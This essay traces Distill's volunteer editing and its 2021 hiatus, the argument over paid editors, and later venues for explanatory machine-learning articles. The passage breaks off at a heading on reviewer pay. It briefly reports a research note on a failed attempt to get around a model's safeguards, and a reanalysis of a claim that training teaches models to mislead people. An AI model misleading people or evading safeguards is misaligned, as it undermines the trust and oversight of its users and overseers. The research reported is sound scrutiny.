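# Paid and volunteer editors in explanatory machine learning publishing after Distill's 2021 hiatus

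## How Distill's volunteer editing worked and why it stopped

Distill was a peer-reviewed online journal of machine learning that operated from 2016 to 2021 at distill.pub. It specialised in clear explanations, many with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Its editors were working researchers who edited without pay. In July 2021 they announced a one-year hiatus, which is now indefinite, according to Distill's home page.

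The founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. They had run Distill informally for some months before launching it in March 2017. In the launch post, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, Carter and Olah (2017) listed OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators and described the journal as an independent organisation. It also had a steering committee, with members from machine learning and user-interface research.

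### Why a journal

The founders wanted to encourage distillation, their term for reworking existing research into a clearer explanation. (The word also refers to training a small model on a large model's outputs, which is unrelated.) *Research Debt*, their essay in the new journal, compared badly explained research to the shortcuts programmers take to finish quickly, which create more work later (Olah and Carter, 2017).

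Suppose N researchers all try to follow one another's work. Each spends an effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and an effort *b* on understanding each colleague's, so each person's total effort grows roughly as *a* + *b*N. More work on the explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*, a trade that improves as the field grows. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so by the essay's estimate, saving each reader one second saved about 30 hours in total. In a 2017 farewell post on the blog, colah.github.io, Olah estimated that most of the posts took 50 to 200 hours of work. On these figures, even a 200-hour article saves readers as much time as it took to write if it saves each of them a little over seven seconds.

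Olah and Carter also argued that distillation is hard because a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They concluded that a field cannot hand the job to less skilled non-experts.

The founders thought that many researchers wanted to write explanations but few did because the profession gave them no credit for it. Olah was writing partly from experience, and admitted in the farewell post that his own expository work often felt illegitimate beside research. He said others had told him of the same insecurity and the same pressure to work on something else. A journal was supposed to fix this by turning explanations into publications that hiring committees could count. Distill therefore set itself up like an ordinary journal, with peer review, a serial number, permanent identifiers for its articles and a place in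 Google Scholar's index. It also refused work that was substantially the same as something already published, because the editors feared that people would otherwise mistake a Distill article for the blog post accompanying a real paper.

Olah also wanted a neutral place where people could collaborate and several authors could put their names at the top. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the owner, and a company's blog excludes people who work elsewhere.

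The journal was also meant to publish interactive articles, which are web articles with diagrams or simulations that readers can manipulate. In an early Distill article on the neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory, readers moved the cursor over a diagram and watched the network's attention shift across the values in that memory. Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, hoped that readers would eventually change the models inside an article and test their own hypotheses. PDFs, the usual format for papers, could not do this, but they are much cheaper to make. Conlen, in *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, a 2021 thesis, called the medium "difficult and costly to produce", since authors have to build with complex general-purpose programming tools and get little guidance on design.

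### From submission to publication

An author had to almost finish an article before submitting it to Distill. Distill warned on its submission page that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. The author laid the article out as a web page with Distill's template, put the files in a repository on GitHub (a site where programmers store and discuss code) and emailed the editors.

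An editor then judged whether the submission looked like a fit, which took about one to four weeks. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers, and peer review took another one to three months, depending heavily on how fast the authors responded. Reviewers and editors posted their comments as GitHub issues, the discussion threads programmers use to report bugs. When Distill accepted an article, the article's repository and reviews became public. Readers could raise objections afterwards, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors might display it in the article's margin.

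Distill's reviewers used a worksheet to score each article from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. One was the significance of the contribution. Five covered scientific integrity, including how well the evidence supported the claims and how easily someone could replicate the results. The other five covered communication: structure, prose, diagram style, diagram impact, and readability given the difficulty of the topic. A correct and important article could still fall well short because of poor communication, and most researchers had no training in the skills needed to improve it.

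Under the journal's original policy, the editors supplied those skills themselves. They helped authors redesign diagrams, improve the prose and rethink how the article presented its ideas, then decided whether to accept it.

*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* is a well-documented example of how closely an editor could be involved in an article. The article explains how a program that learns by trial and error estimates the value of the situations it encounters. According to the contributions note in Greydanus and Olah (2019), Olah introduced the central concept and the structure, and Sam Greydanus drafted the text and figures, then refined them under Olah's guidance. Carter, the other founding editor, advised on the diagrams and interactive parts. Because Olah was an author, Distill's conflict-of-interest rules barred him from any role in the review.

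Greydanus described the experience in a 2020 blog post with the same title as the article. He had deleted everything and started again a couple of times. He advised authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, both to get from first idea to final draft and to go through review. He still recommended the process because the editors had "spent a lot of time teaching me the skills" and he thought it made him a better researcher. His article was accepted and one of the founders was his co-author, so his account shows the editing close to its best. He was later one of the four people who drafted the announcement that closed the journal.

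### The 2018 update

The strain was public well before that. *Distill Update 2018*, which the editors published in August 2018, already outlines most of what they would write in 2021.

Distill had published 12 papers, which had drawn over a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. The papers averaged 23 citations each, enough to put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. Its editors called that comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that people will cite. With only 12 papers, one or two highly cited ones can also account for much of the average.

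The editors of the 12 papers mentored authors unpaid, on top of their jobs as researchers, and this could take 20 to 80 hours per article. Twelve articles at 80 hours each would come to 960 hours, about half a working year for one person. The true total could be lower or higher, since not every article needed that much help and some of the mentoring went to submissions that Distill never published. The editors described themselves as severely over capacity. They also found it paralysing to both mentor an author and judge the same author's work, and as a result some authors got slow and indecisive reviews.

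The founders had set up the Distill Prize to reward outstanding explanations, but it ran into similar trouble. It drew 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good process for judging those. They had not yet awarded the prize, and partly blamed their own perfectionism for the delay.

The editors announced several remedies. The largest was to drop the mentorship policy. Distill would consider only complete articles and judge them as they stood, and the editors would help authors in ways that could reach many people at once. When an article raised a conflict of interest, which was common in such a small community, they would appoint an independent researcher as its acting editor. Previously they had relied on members of the steering committee. They also wanted more short articles. They planned to recruit more editors, starting with Arvind Satyanarayan,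 a specialist in data visualisation and human-computer interaction, and to expand slowly into other disciplines when they found the right people.

According to the update, the new editor positions were for volunteers "with no compensation" apart from the satisfaction of advancing a new kind of publishing. Candidates also had to be deeply aligned with Distill's unusual values, which probably made the search harder.

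Distill's output stayed small. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists five Distill articles from 2017 and eight from 2019. The editors seem to have kept mentoring authors after Distill dropped its mentorship policy. Greydanus, whose article came out the following year, described long hours of teaching from the editorial team. Some of that teaching may have come from Olah as a co-author, or begun under the old policy. But the editors later gave a similar account, saying that they had cut back their help over time and that every article still needed significant work.

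### The July 2021 announcement

Distill's editors explained why they were stopping in *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), an essay published on 2 July 2021. They blamed "structural friction" from running a journal and reported that several volunteers had burned out.

Long hours contributed to the end of Distill's volunteer editing. The editors spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, which they compared to writing a short article of their own, except that nobody saw the work. They had set a standard they could not sustain, had never decided how much they owed people who submitted articles, and constantly felt they were falling short.

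Much of the editors' effort also came too late. Mentoring helps most early in a project, with a few people whose interests are close to the mentor's, but journal editors work with whoever submits, after the foundations of the article are set. Many authors also had not realised how much work a Distill article would be.

Editors also had to both help authors and judge their work, a conflict already described in the 2018 update. An editor who had championed an author for weeks might then have to reject the article, which was hard for both of them. Extensive help could amount to authorship, and authors sometimes offered the editor co-authorship. The editors thought this would have been a healthy reward for tens of hours of work. But a co-author could not judge the article independently, and even when another editor made the decision, publishing another article with an editor's name on it reinforced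 a complaint that Distill existed to promote its own staff.

The complaint had a basis in Distill's publication record. Olah or Carter is an author of thirteen of its thirty entries, excluding two editorial notices. That includes eight of the twelve papers published before the 2018 update and five of the eighteen entries published later. The count probably understates the overlap, because some entries are threads that gather several articles and it leaves out everyone else who edited at some point. The editors explained that very few people care about this kind of work, so the same people were bound to be both authors and editors. They considered the articles a public good but held back several that they believed readers would have valued, because of how publishing them would look. This was a real loss for a journal that published eight papers in a good year.

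The founders had imagined fast reviews with deeply involved editors, but by 2021 the editors were tired, and review had become slow and much like any other journal's. They were no longer sure that their review added enough to justify the wait. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill did some harm, because it might discourage others from starting something better and because it promoted a level of editing that its own volunteers had been unable to sustain.

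In the section on burnout, Distill's editors reduced the problem to two risk factors, conflicting goals and unachievable goals. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles while also being an independent venue.

The editors came to doubt the whole project because they had changed their minds about two of its premises. Exhaustion alone might have led to a smaller journal or a new team.

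After four years, Distill's editors no longer believed that publishing there did much to win academic credit for unconventional work. They thought open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones had not changed their views. The editors offered no survey or hiring records, and four years with some thirty entries is a short time in which to change academic custom. Distill's citations do not settle the question either, because researchers can cite an article that a hiring committee ignores. In 2018, Kent Anderson, of the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argued that Distill needed an editorial board and a management layer if it was serious about being an academic journal. Stephen Downes, a writer on education, replied that people already took it seriously.

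The other premise was that authors lacked a venue. The editors now thought that the main bottleneck was the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. This view is better supported. The evidence includes their own warning of 100 hours or more, Greydanus's doubled timetable, and Conlen's description of the tools. Having a journal that will publish interactive articles does little to get them made.

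The editors also doubted the value of journal-led peer review in general. They argued that most papers are read by only a few researchers, often the same people who review them, and that it isn't clear how many errors review catches. Distill had once published six comments on a disputed paper, along with its authors' replies. The editors concluded from exercises like this that reviewers work far harder when they think a paper matters and when their comments will count as a contribution. For most articles they now favoured self-publication, in which authors post the work on their own site or a preprint server without needing a journal to accept it. A website made for a single article could even provide the neutral venue that Olah had wanted from a journal.

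The editors were still proud of Distill. In the announcement, they said its value came from mentorship for authors and would-be authors, the free template, the excellent articles written by people involved in the journal, and the encouragement and community it gave to others. They did not think any of this depended on Distill being a journal, and suspected that the journal structure got in the way.

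When they announced the hiatus, Distill's editors did not ask for paid staff. They noted that they volunteered on top of their regular jobs, but they did not suggest that salaries would have changed the outcome or explain why they hadn't looked for any. They considered handing the journal to other people but decided against it because they thought so much of its value lay in showing one "weird and idiosyncratic vision", which they preferred to preserve as it was rather than dilute with weaker editing. They welcomed anyone who wanted to try something similar to use the template.

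Distill went ahead with papers already under review. It published two introductions to graph neural networks, which work on data made up of nodes and the links between them, after the hiatus notice. It has published nothing since.

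## Would paid editors and production staff have saved Distill?

Distill's editors never proposed paying anyone, but a few of its readers called for paid staff, mostly in comments on online forums. These proposals were a few paragraphs long and didn't include a budget.

The fullest case for paid staff came after the hiatus announcement, in an online discussion about how to interest more academics in AI safety. Someone had raised the idea of a journal for the field, citing Distill as a warning of how hard journals are to run. One participant thought money could solve the problem the announcement described. In this participant's view, Distill had failed because a shortage of resources led to burnout, not because academia had no place for it. Senior people were spending 50 hours on a single draft, which no ordinary publication could sustain, but plenty of junior and mid-level machine learning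 practitioners, designers and front-end engineers could do that work. A funder could pay them more than the usual non-profit salary, and the total would still be modest compared with other spending on AI safety. The participant conceded that hiring could not replace the founders' prestige and vision.

Another participant believed the editors when they said that a draft needed 50 hours. In this participant's view, Distill was short of highly skilled people with a particular aesthetic sense and a commitment to the project. Hiring juniors would at first make the shortage worse, because training and managing them might take longer than doing the work alone for the first six months or so. An editor who tried it part-time would soon burn out. The participant wanted at least two full-time editors with a shared vision and a plan for training others, then decided the comment had been too negative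 and added that a funded retry would still be exciting. The previous participant would have spent the money on assistants, while this one would have paid editors to work full-time.

### How much work there was

Editing Distill's articles took roughly 300 hours a year, or about a sixth of a full-time job. This figure is extrapolated from the 20 to 80 hours of editing per article that Distill reported in its August 2018 update. Distill's article list shows 12 articles from the roughly two years before that update and 18 entries from the three years after it. Both periods average about six a year, although two of the later entries are threads that gather several articles. At 50 hours each, the midpoint of Distill's range, six articles take 300 hours a year, and the full range gives 120 to 480 hours.

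The estimate leaves out the time spent on submissions the editors rejected, on finding reviewers and reading their reports, and on correspondence and policy. It also leaves out the Distill Prize, where two hours on each of the 59 entries would have added almost 120 hours. Someone also had to maintain the software, which automatically rebuilt each draft and posted it at a password-protected address so that authors could show it to colleagues.

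The estimate may be too high, because Olah or Carter was an author of eight of the first 12 articles, and some of the hours spent improving those articles were spent writing rather than editing. The writing still took up the same evenings and weekends. If each of the eight articles took 100 hours, a figure Distill told authors to expect, the total would be 800 hours over two years, shared with the co-authors.

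Three hundred hours a year is nearly six hours a week, or about three each for two editors, but the work doesn't arrive evenly. When an author sends a new draft, the editor loses a weekend to it, with nothing to show for it in public. Even a few extra hours a week, on average, can burn out people who already have a full-time research job.

The estimate is also evidence against hiring two full-time editors for a journal of Distill's size. Together they would work about 3,600 hours a year, or 600 hours for each of six articles, which is twelve times the hours per article that had worn the volunteers out. That makes sense only if the journal publishes far more, or if its staff write and build much of each article. One half-time editor could have covered the editing hours, but a journal with one editor stops when that person leaves. Distill wanted a second editor for any new subject it took on,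 to avoid "a single point of failure".

### What staff could have taken over

Designers and copy editors could have taken over much of the editors' work on diagrams and prose. They might have helped authors even more than editors, since few authors had design skills.

Oderinwale (2025) likewise argues in *Distilling Research at Scale* that each Distill article required a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. This slightly overstates the case, since four of Distill's thirty entries have a single author, though the editors may have supplied the skills those authors lacked. A salaried designer and a salaried developer would fill two of the three roles.

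Oderinwale instead recommends templates and visualisation libraries that researchers can reuse, community contributions, as on Wikipedia, and grants or academic credit for explanatory work. A researcher who uses t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, could then embed an existing interactive explanation of it instead of building one. Oderinwale concedes that somebody must first make a stock of such explanations, which takes a lot of work, and that people often don't contribute when they can. Most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on preprints, have no comments. So the plan probably needs paid work at the start, even if it needs no permanent editors.

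Production staff would have helped less where making the diagram was part of working out the idea. Gabriel Goh wrote an article for Distill on momentum, a technique that speeds up training by carrying over part of each previous step. According to Distill's 2018 update, he found gaps in his thinking while building the interactive version. A developer could have built a diagram from his notes, but Goh might then have missed the gaps. Designers also could not have done the studying an author does before there is anything to hand over. Greydanus prepared for his article by re-reading a textbook, watching a lecture series and spending long hours at a whiteboard.

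A separate online argument about whether money can buy good explanations followed a call for more people to distil AI safety research and a contest for doing so. A sceptic held that almost nobody can reliably explain things well, including people who sometimes manage it, and that the skill is hard to learn alone. If so, money mostly produces more mediocre explanations. Mentoring would help, but it reaches few people and leaves the mentor's knowledge unwritten. The sceptic wanted people to study explanation as a science and find techniques that others could learn, much as students who begin by writing terrible proofs improve with a course, with money and mentoring in supporting roles.

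One reply was that funding can work even when good explainers are rare, as long as funders can find them. Finding them should be easier than spotting good research, since explanations are public and a non-specialist can judge them. But readers can feel they have understood something when they haven't, so a funder should check whether readers can use what they learned. Oderinwale suggested that projects measure how much readers' comprehension improves, which would provide such a check.

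The reply seems right about Distill. A funder would not have had to search for good explainers, because Distill had already published them and invited some of its authors to become editors. Greydanus's account suggests that others could learn the skill too, given enough of an experienced editor's time. But the experienced editors were researchers with jobs. A salary would have given them time to edit only if they were willing to do less research or if their employers had released them for part of the week. The hiatus announcement doesn't indicate whether any of them wanted that.

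### Problems that more hours would not solve

Paying the same editors would not have made it easier for them to reject an article after mentoring its author for weeks. The journal needed different people to mentor authors and to decide on acceptance. Volunteers can divide the work this way in principle, and Distill already appointed outside editors when there was a conflict of interest, but a paid mentor with no say over acceptance would have made it much easier to separate the two jobs for every article.

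Even with paid staff, Distill would have had to decide when to start mentoring authors. If mentoring begins before acceptance, the journal pays for work on articles that it later rejects. If it begins afterwards, the advice comes too late, as Distill's editors complained. A publisher can avoid this dilemma by commissioning articles from authors it chooses at the outset, as many magazines do. Commissioning would have suited the mentoring well, but Distill would have given up much of its claim to be a journal that judged whatever researchers sent in.

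Paying editors could have made the suspicion about their own articles worse, because a salaried editor who published in Distill would have looked more compromised than a volunteer. The journal could have satisfied critics by barring paid editors from publishing in it, but it would have lost its most frequent contributors. It might have worked better to have salaried staff handle editorial decisions and production while the founders kept writing as outside authors.

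Paid staff would have done least to resolve the editors' doubts about the journal itself, which they no longer thought worth running and did not want to hand over. A funder could have paid a new team to use the open-source template under another name, but the new journal would have lacked the reputation that made Distill attractive to fund.

In 2018 Distill's editors considered lowering the journal's standards, but decided that a small journal was fine as long as its content was outstanding. One commenter in another forum discussion thought this was the real mistake, and would have accepted plainer writing and uglier diagrams in exchange for more papers with working code and some interactivity. That change would have cost nothing, but Distill would have lost most of what readers admired. Without a limit on how polished an article had to be, extra staff time could easily have gone into making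 the same six articles a year more elaborate.

### Two publishers with paid staff

Asimov Press, an online publisher of essays about science, had much of what the second forum participant asked for. It began with two full-time editors and later hired an art director, and it also had a copy editor and dozens of fact-checkers, artists and proofreaders. From January 2024, it published 149 original articles in a little over two years. That is between five and six a month, about as many as Distill published in a year. Asimov Press had an advantage, since its essays didn't need interactive diagrams or academic peer review, but volunteers working at weekends would find it hard to sustain that output.

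Asimov Press still paused in April 2026. In *That's All, for Now*, its founder wrote that the decision was "not related to funding". The press had received two years of support from the company Asimov, as well as grants from the Astera Institute and Stripe. Having two editors protects a publication when one leaves, but both left together for new projects. The founder also wrote of new leaders when the press returns, and so at least seems open to the kind of handover that Distill's editors refused.

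The notice also supports the warning about management. The founder had been to journalism school but still found that managing people, recruiting writers and checking facts were nothing like what the school had taught. Both editors learned by trial and error. Researchers moving into full-time editing would probably have had even more to learn.

Knowledge Futures, a non-profit that develops PubPub, a tool for building academic publishing sites, employed developers, designers and other staff but ran into trouble with funding. Its *Not Enough* (2025) explains that it hired on the strength of a funder's promise of three years of support, and that the funder then withheld the second half. Knowledge Futures asked for the remaining money in the summer of 2024 and, after five months of negotiation, received a small bridging grant with new targets. By its own account it met those targets in early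 2025, but the funder still declined to pay. Knowledge Futures laid off many of its staff at once.

Knowledge Futures called its reliance on one funder its critical mistake. The funder is unnamed and its account is missing. The organisation's earlier attempt to earn its own income is just as relevant to Distill. It had asked the communities that used PubPub to pay what they could, and found that most could not afford to support its development. Those with money wanted custom features that the free version didn't offer. It was trying to get richer customers to subsidise the others when the grant fell through. A free journal of explanations has a similar problem, because its readers benefit without paying and its authors already give it their time.

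Both organisations were chosen because they stopped, so they can't show how often paid publishers fail or whether volunteers do worse. They do show two risks that salaries either create or fail to remove. Distill could stop accepting submissions without putting anyone out of work, and its articles stayed online. Knowledge Futures had to set money aside to keep the older version of PubPub running for another eighteen months while its users found somewhere else to publish. That version is due to close on 31 December 2026.

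## Where explanatory articles were published after Distill

Since 2021, authors who might once have submitted to Distill have had at least four other places to publish: their own websites, a company's website, a visualisation workshop and a conference's blog. In each case, someone still does part of the work Distill's editors did, but only the company pays staff to do it.

### Self-publication

Distill's editors expected most authors to publish their own work, and gave David Ha as an example. He and his collaborators used Distill's free template for their article *World Models* and published it on its own website through GitHub Pages, which turns a folder of files into a site. Authors who self-publish do all the writing, design and programming themselves, and any pay for their time comes from their employer.

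Authors who self-publish also have to find their own reviewers. Distill's editors thought this often worked better than a journal's review, where the authors have the most at stake but little control, and the editors and overworked reviewers have less reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments move quickly, and the colleagues try to help instead of deciding whether to accept the article. This argument is convincing for someone at a large laboratory with many colleagues. But the editors also acknowledged that journals can give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it, and self-publication doesn't provide that feedback.

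Self-published articles are also harder to find and cite. According to Oderinwale, academic search engines tend to favour PDFs in journals. An author who wants a permanent identifier has to pay fees, keep the article's hosting stable and maintain its records. Distill did this for its authors. Oderinwale proposes a shared publisher that would sponsor identifiers for individuals and small journals, which would restore a useful Distill service without requiring editors.

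### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill published a lot of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes its interpretability work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website of long articles with interactive figures. Chris Olah, who co-founded Distill, helps lead Anthropic's interpretability team.

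*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, July 2026) is an example of what salaried staff can produce. It describes a small set of concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. In one figure, the model has to count to five while introspecting. Readers can move the cursor over a grid to see which word ranks highest at each stage of the model's processing, and can pin a word to follow it. The words "halfway" and "done" appear during processing, though neither is in the prompt or the answer.

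The article has sixteen authors. Two, Adam Pearce and Wes Gurnee, built the interactive figures, and another prepared the code for release. Three colleagues helped review the article and a fourth helped publish it. Pearce had previously contributed an interactive article to the VISxAI workshop in 2021 and given its closing talk in 2024.

Anthropic gets outside comment by invitation. Gurnee and colleagues thanked 23 people, including philosophers and neuroscientists, for feedback on drafts of their article, and the company asked seven of them to write public commentaries. The team had done something similar for an earlier article, borrowing the idea from Distill's discussion of a disputed paper.

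The commentaries led to changes in the article. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, exchanged several rounds of comments with one author while the article was still a draft. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the first draft lacked evidence that a concept enters the model's workspace all at once, as their theory says happens in the brain. Anthropic's researchers then added a test with ambiguous input. The model's early layers represented the ambiguity, and its later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache added this result to their commentary but still did not consider the point fully demonstrated. Another commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated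 some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

Few journal reviewers do this much. The effort supports the Distill editors' belief that reviewers work harder on papers that matter. However, this paper was unusually prominent, and most explanatory articles would struggle to attract a famous neuroscientist. Anthropic also chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. A critic the company had not chosen complained, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, that the paper was too big for a commentator to address everything promptly, and thought the difference between press releases and research was shrinking.

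The team also publishes less finished work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Even these notes get some editing. One, about a failed attempt to get around a model's safeguards, names two colleagues as its editors. Distill's volunteers might have lasted longer if they had allowed themselves to publish more work at this standard.

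### The VISxAI workshop

Distill's editors recommended VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI, in their hiatus announcement. The workshop has met every year since 2018 at IEEE VIS, a visualisation research conference. IEEE VIS scheduled the ninth workshop for 9 November 2026. Its organisers come from Google DeepMind, Apple, IBM and three universities.

Of the four routes, VISxAI is closest to Distill's idea of what an article should be. Every submission has to be visual and interactive, and authors may use Distill's format or any other. They can also send a conventional paper, but VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) stated that reviewers might ignore it, because the interactive article had to stand on its own. The organisers also give awards every year, while Distill had trouble giving any.

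The VISxAI workshop is small, with twelve short talks in 2024 and nine in 2025. *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025) lists 19 committee members and reviewers, who had about a month between the submission deadline and the decisions. Accepted authors then had three weeks to prepare final versions. A reviewer can point out a confusing diagram in that time, but could hardly teach an author to design a better one. The organisers avoid Distill's exhausting commitments partly because they don't offer to bring weak submissions up to standard.

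### The ICLR blog track

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, started a blog post track in 2022. Authors can explain earlier research, criticise it or report ideas that failed. The organisers took almost the opposite approach to VISxAI, asking for ideas and clear writing rather than elaborate interactive graphics. They cite Distill's "100+ hours" as an example of what they want to avoid.

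ICLR's 2026 conference included 58 posters from its blog track (ICLR, 2026), more than the number of articles Distill published in any single year. If each of the 58 posts had received 50 hours of editing, as some early Distill articles did, the editing would have taken about 2,900 hours, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. ICLR can publish this many because the blog track's authors do the production themselves.

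Posts submitted to ICLR still use a version of Distill's design. Under ICLR's 2026 instructions, an author writes a post in a simple text format, uses a setting to apply a Distill-style layout, and submits the files through GitHub. Software then builds the page and posts it at a public address for reviewers. The reviews are double-blind, so authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's names, although a reviewer who looked through the file history might find the author's.

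The track also has strict rules that address the complaint that Distill promoted its own staff. Authors may not use a post to advertise their own or their laboratory's past publications, a rule that would exclude many articles like those Anthropic's team writes about its own research. Authors must also declare any conflict of interest with the people whose work they discuss, and if there is one, reviewers check that the post is critical enough.

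ICLR's blog post track suits authors who want to explain or test other people's work. In one of the 2026 posts (ICLR, 2026), Clara Meister derived the mathematics of a common method for splitting text into pieces for a language model, because she could find no existing derivation. In another, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined a paper from the previous year's conference that argued a standard training method can teach models to mislead people. They found major bugs in its code, and after correcting them for one experiment, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. Distill's editors had wanted more of this close scrutiny of important papers, and in this case the review was itself published.

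### What authors gained and lost

The table compares the help and recognition an author could expect from each route.

| | Mentorship | Design help | Neutral ground | Selection | Citable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-publication | Whatever the authors arrange | Free template | Yes, on a separate website | None | Authors arrange their own |
| Transformer Circuits | From colleagues | Salaried staff | No, it belongs to Anthropic | By the company | Suggested citation with a web address |
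| VISxAI | Reviewers' comments | None | Yes | Peer review | Listing in the workshop programme |
| ICLR blog track | Reviewers' comments | Template and automatic page building | Yes | Double-blind peer review | Yearly archive and optional poster |

The main loss from Distill's hiatus is mentorship from outside an author's own circle. Sam Greydanus learned from Distill's editors without having to work for them. Someone in his position today could get useful criticism from VISxAI or ICLR, but would need to find a teacher elsewhere. New staff at Anthropic can learn from specialists, but an author would have to be hired there first.

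ICLR's organisers see a similar gap in blogging generally. In their view, few researchers manage to keep an active blog, and many of those who do are already well established. Companies have teams of designers and writers to polish their blogs, while everyone else is trying to build a career through conventional publications. A company therefore helps its authors both by paying them to write the article and by employing people who can make the figures.

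An author without a company's support has to do small technical jobs as well as write. Previewing an ICLR post in the recommended way requires three pieces of software, and according to ICLR's guide, small mistakes can be very hard to trace. An author who wants an interactive figure has to build it separately. Some people can do all of this. Yi Zhe Ang, for example, presented a solo interactive article on matrices at VISxAI in 2024. But a workshop that selects finished articles mostly reaches people like Ang, who already have both scientific and design skills. Others need a co-author with the missing skill, and one article at the 2025 workshop had eight authors.

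The two volunteer-run venues deal with this gap differently. ICLR puts less weight on design, so a researcher with a good explanation and plain diagrams can compete. VISxAI still asks for interactivity and accepts that few people will provide it. ICLR's approach is probably better for most explanations, because a clear derivation often doesn't need interactive figures. It is worse for ideas that readers can grasp only by changing something and watching what happens, and people who write about those ideas still need the help that Distill gave.

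### Attempts to reduce the work

In 2025 the Topos Institute, a research organisation, published Oderinwale's proposal for reusing interactive figures through frames, which let a web page display a live figure from another site. This is more realistic for ordinary research papers now that the preprint server arXiv offers papers as web pages as well as PDFs. However, authors still have to submit in LaTeX, a typesetting system designed for print, which limits what they can include.

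The proposal would help most with standard methods that appear in hundreds of papers, and less with a new idea, because nobody has built a figure for it yet. Oderinwale gives no measurements of the hours reuse would save.

Anthropic's team already reuses its figures to some extent. Gurnee and colleagues had built their interactive viewer for their own research, then attached a version to the article and used it for several other examples. They would have needed the tool even if they had never published, so for the article they only had to adapt it. This gives a group that explains its own research an advantage over an author explaining someone else's work, who usually has no such tool.

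ICLR automated part of its production because many submissions in 2022 needed reworking after they went online. The organisers now have authors build and check their pages before review, which should catch errors earlier and save the organisers some trouble, but also moves some of the work to authors. ICLR says the change was meant to lighten the load on authors too, but doesn't report how much time anyone saved.

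AI tools could save much more time. IEEE VIS 2026 also included VISxGenAI, a workshop on AI agents and visualisation. In the workshop description, the organisers imagine agents that produce visualisations and communicate what they find "at a speed and scale beyond human capability". This is an expectation without figures for time saved, and it mostly concerns analysing data rather than teaching a concept.

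AI coding tools have almost certainly made interactive figures easier to program than they were in 2021. This should help authors who understand an idea well but can't build web graphics, and it may help them more than any template. It will help less if authors haven't yet worked out what the figure should show. Authors who have an AI agent build their figures may also miss the kind of gaps that Gabriel Goh found by building his own diagrams.

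## The Alignment Journal: paying reviewers but not scientific editors

The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed journal about designing AI systems that share human values. The forum participants who discussed funding such a journal in 2021 wanted to pay for editing, but the people who announced it in 2026 decided to pay reviewers instead.

They regard peer review as a public good that researchers undersupply, because an individual reviewer gains little from doing it well. In their view, machine learning conferences rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers, and online forums give expert scrutiny only to the most popular posts. They want to pay a suitable expert to give each paper their full attention.

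### Who does the work

Eight senior editors decide what the journal publishes and who joins the board. They can handle a paper themselves, but usually recruit an action editor, who chooses the reviewers and leads the discussion while a senior editor supervises. The full board hears appeals. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations and draft policy, and defer to the board on scholarly matters. Yonatan Cale, the software lead, is building the journal's editorial system, and Kristi Uustalu, the head of operations, manages communications, scheduling and finances. Seven senior researchers advise the journal without handling papers.

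The founders mentioned that they were "paying reviewers and not editors" while explaining why a reviewer, rather than an editor, should write the public assessment that accompanies each paper. Because the editors are unpaid, the journal has to limit their workload. The founders also saw editors as moderators who don't examine a paper's details, and asked why they wouldn't pay editors who did strictly more work than a reviewer. This reasoning supports giving unpaid editors little work more than it supports leaving them unpaid.

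The job may be hard to keep small. The founders also expect editors to reject weak submissions, persuade busy experts to review the rest, grade the reviews, end unproductive arguments and negotiate wording that authors and reviewers can both accept. They cite a survey in which 75% of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their work. To help, they are developing a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers, including people from neighbouring fields whom an editor might not know. If a suggestion is bad, the editor loses only the time it takes to dismiss it.

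Still, this is a lighter job than the one that exhausted Distill's editors, who spent much of their time improving authors' drafts. The Alignment Journal grew out of the proceedings of ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences. In a 2025 update, *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organisers offered authors limited mentorship. They accepted that an editor would both mentor and judge authors because the publication was small, with about 25 submissions, and planned to separate the roles if the number of papers grew.

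When the founders introduced the team, they did not say which members receive salaries. They had earlier looked for a part-time operations lead and expected to have "significant resources (staff and software)" for converting papers into web pages, which suggests that some of the work is paid. Riedel lists a job on an online profile as a senior research scientist at NTT Research, a company laboratory that gives the journal in-kind support. That support could include Riedel's time, but the founders haven't specified what it is. It is also unclear whether their remark about unpaid editors covers the managing editors.

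The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added a smaller grant. Principles of Intelligence, the journal's parent organisation, is its fiscal sponsor until it can become an independent non-profit. The founders eventually want a broad base of funders, which would protect the journal from a sudden loss like the one at Knowledge Futures. They plan to charge authors nothing, so the journal will need new grants each year as long as it pays reviewers.

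### What a reviewer earns

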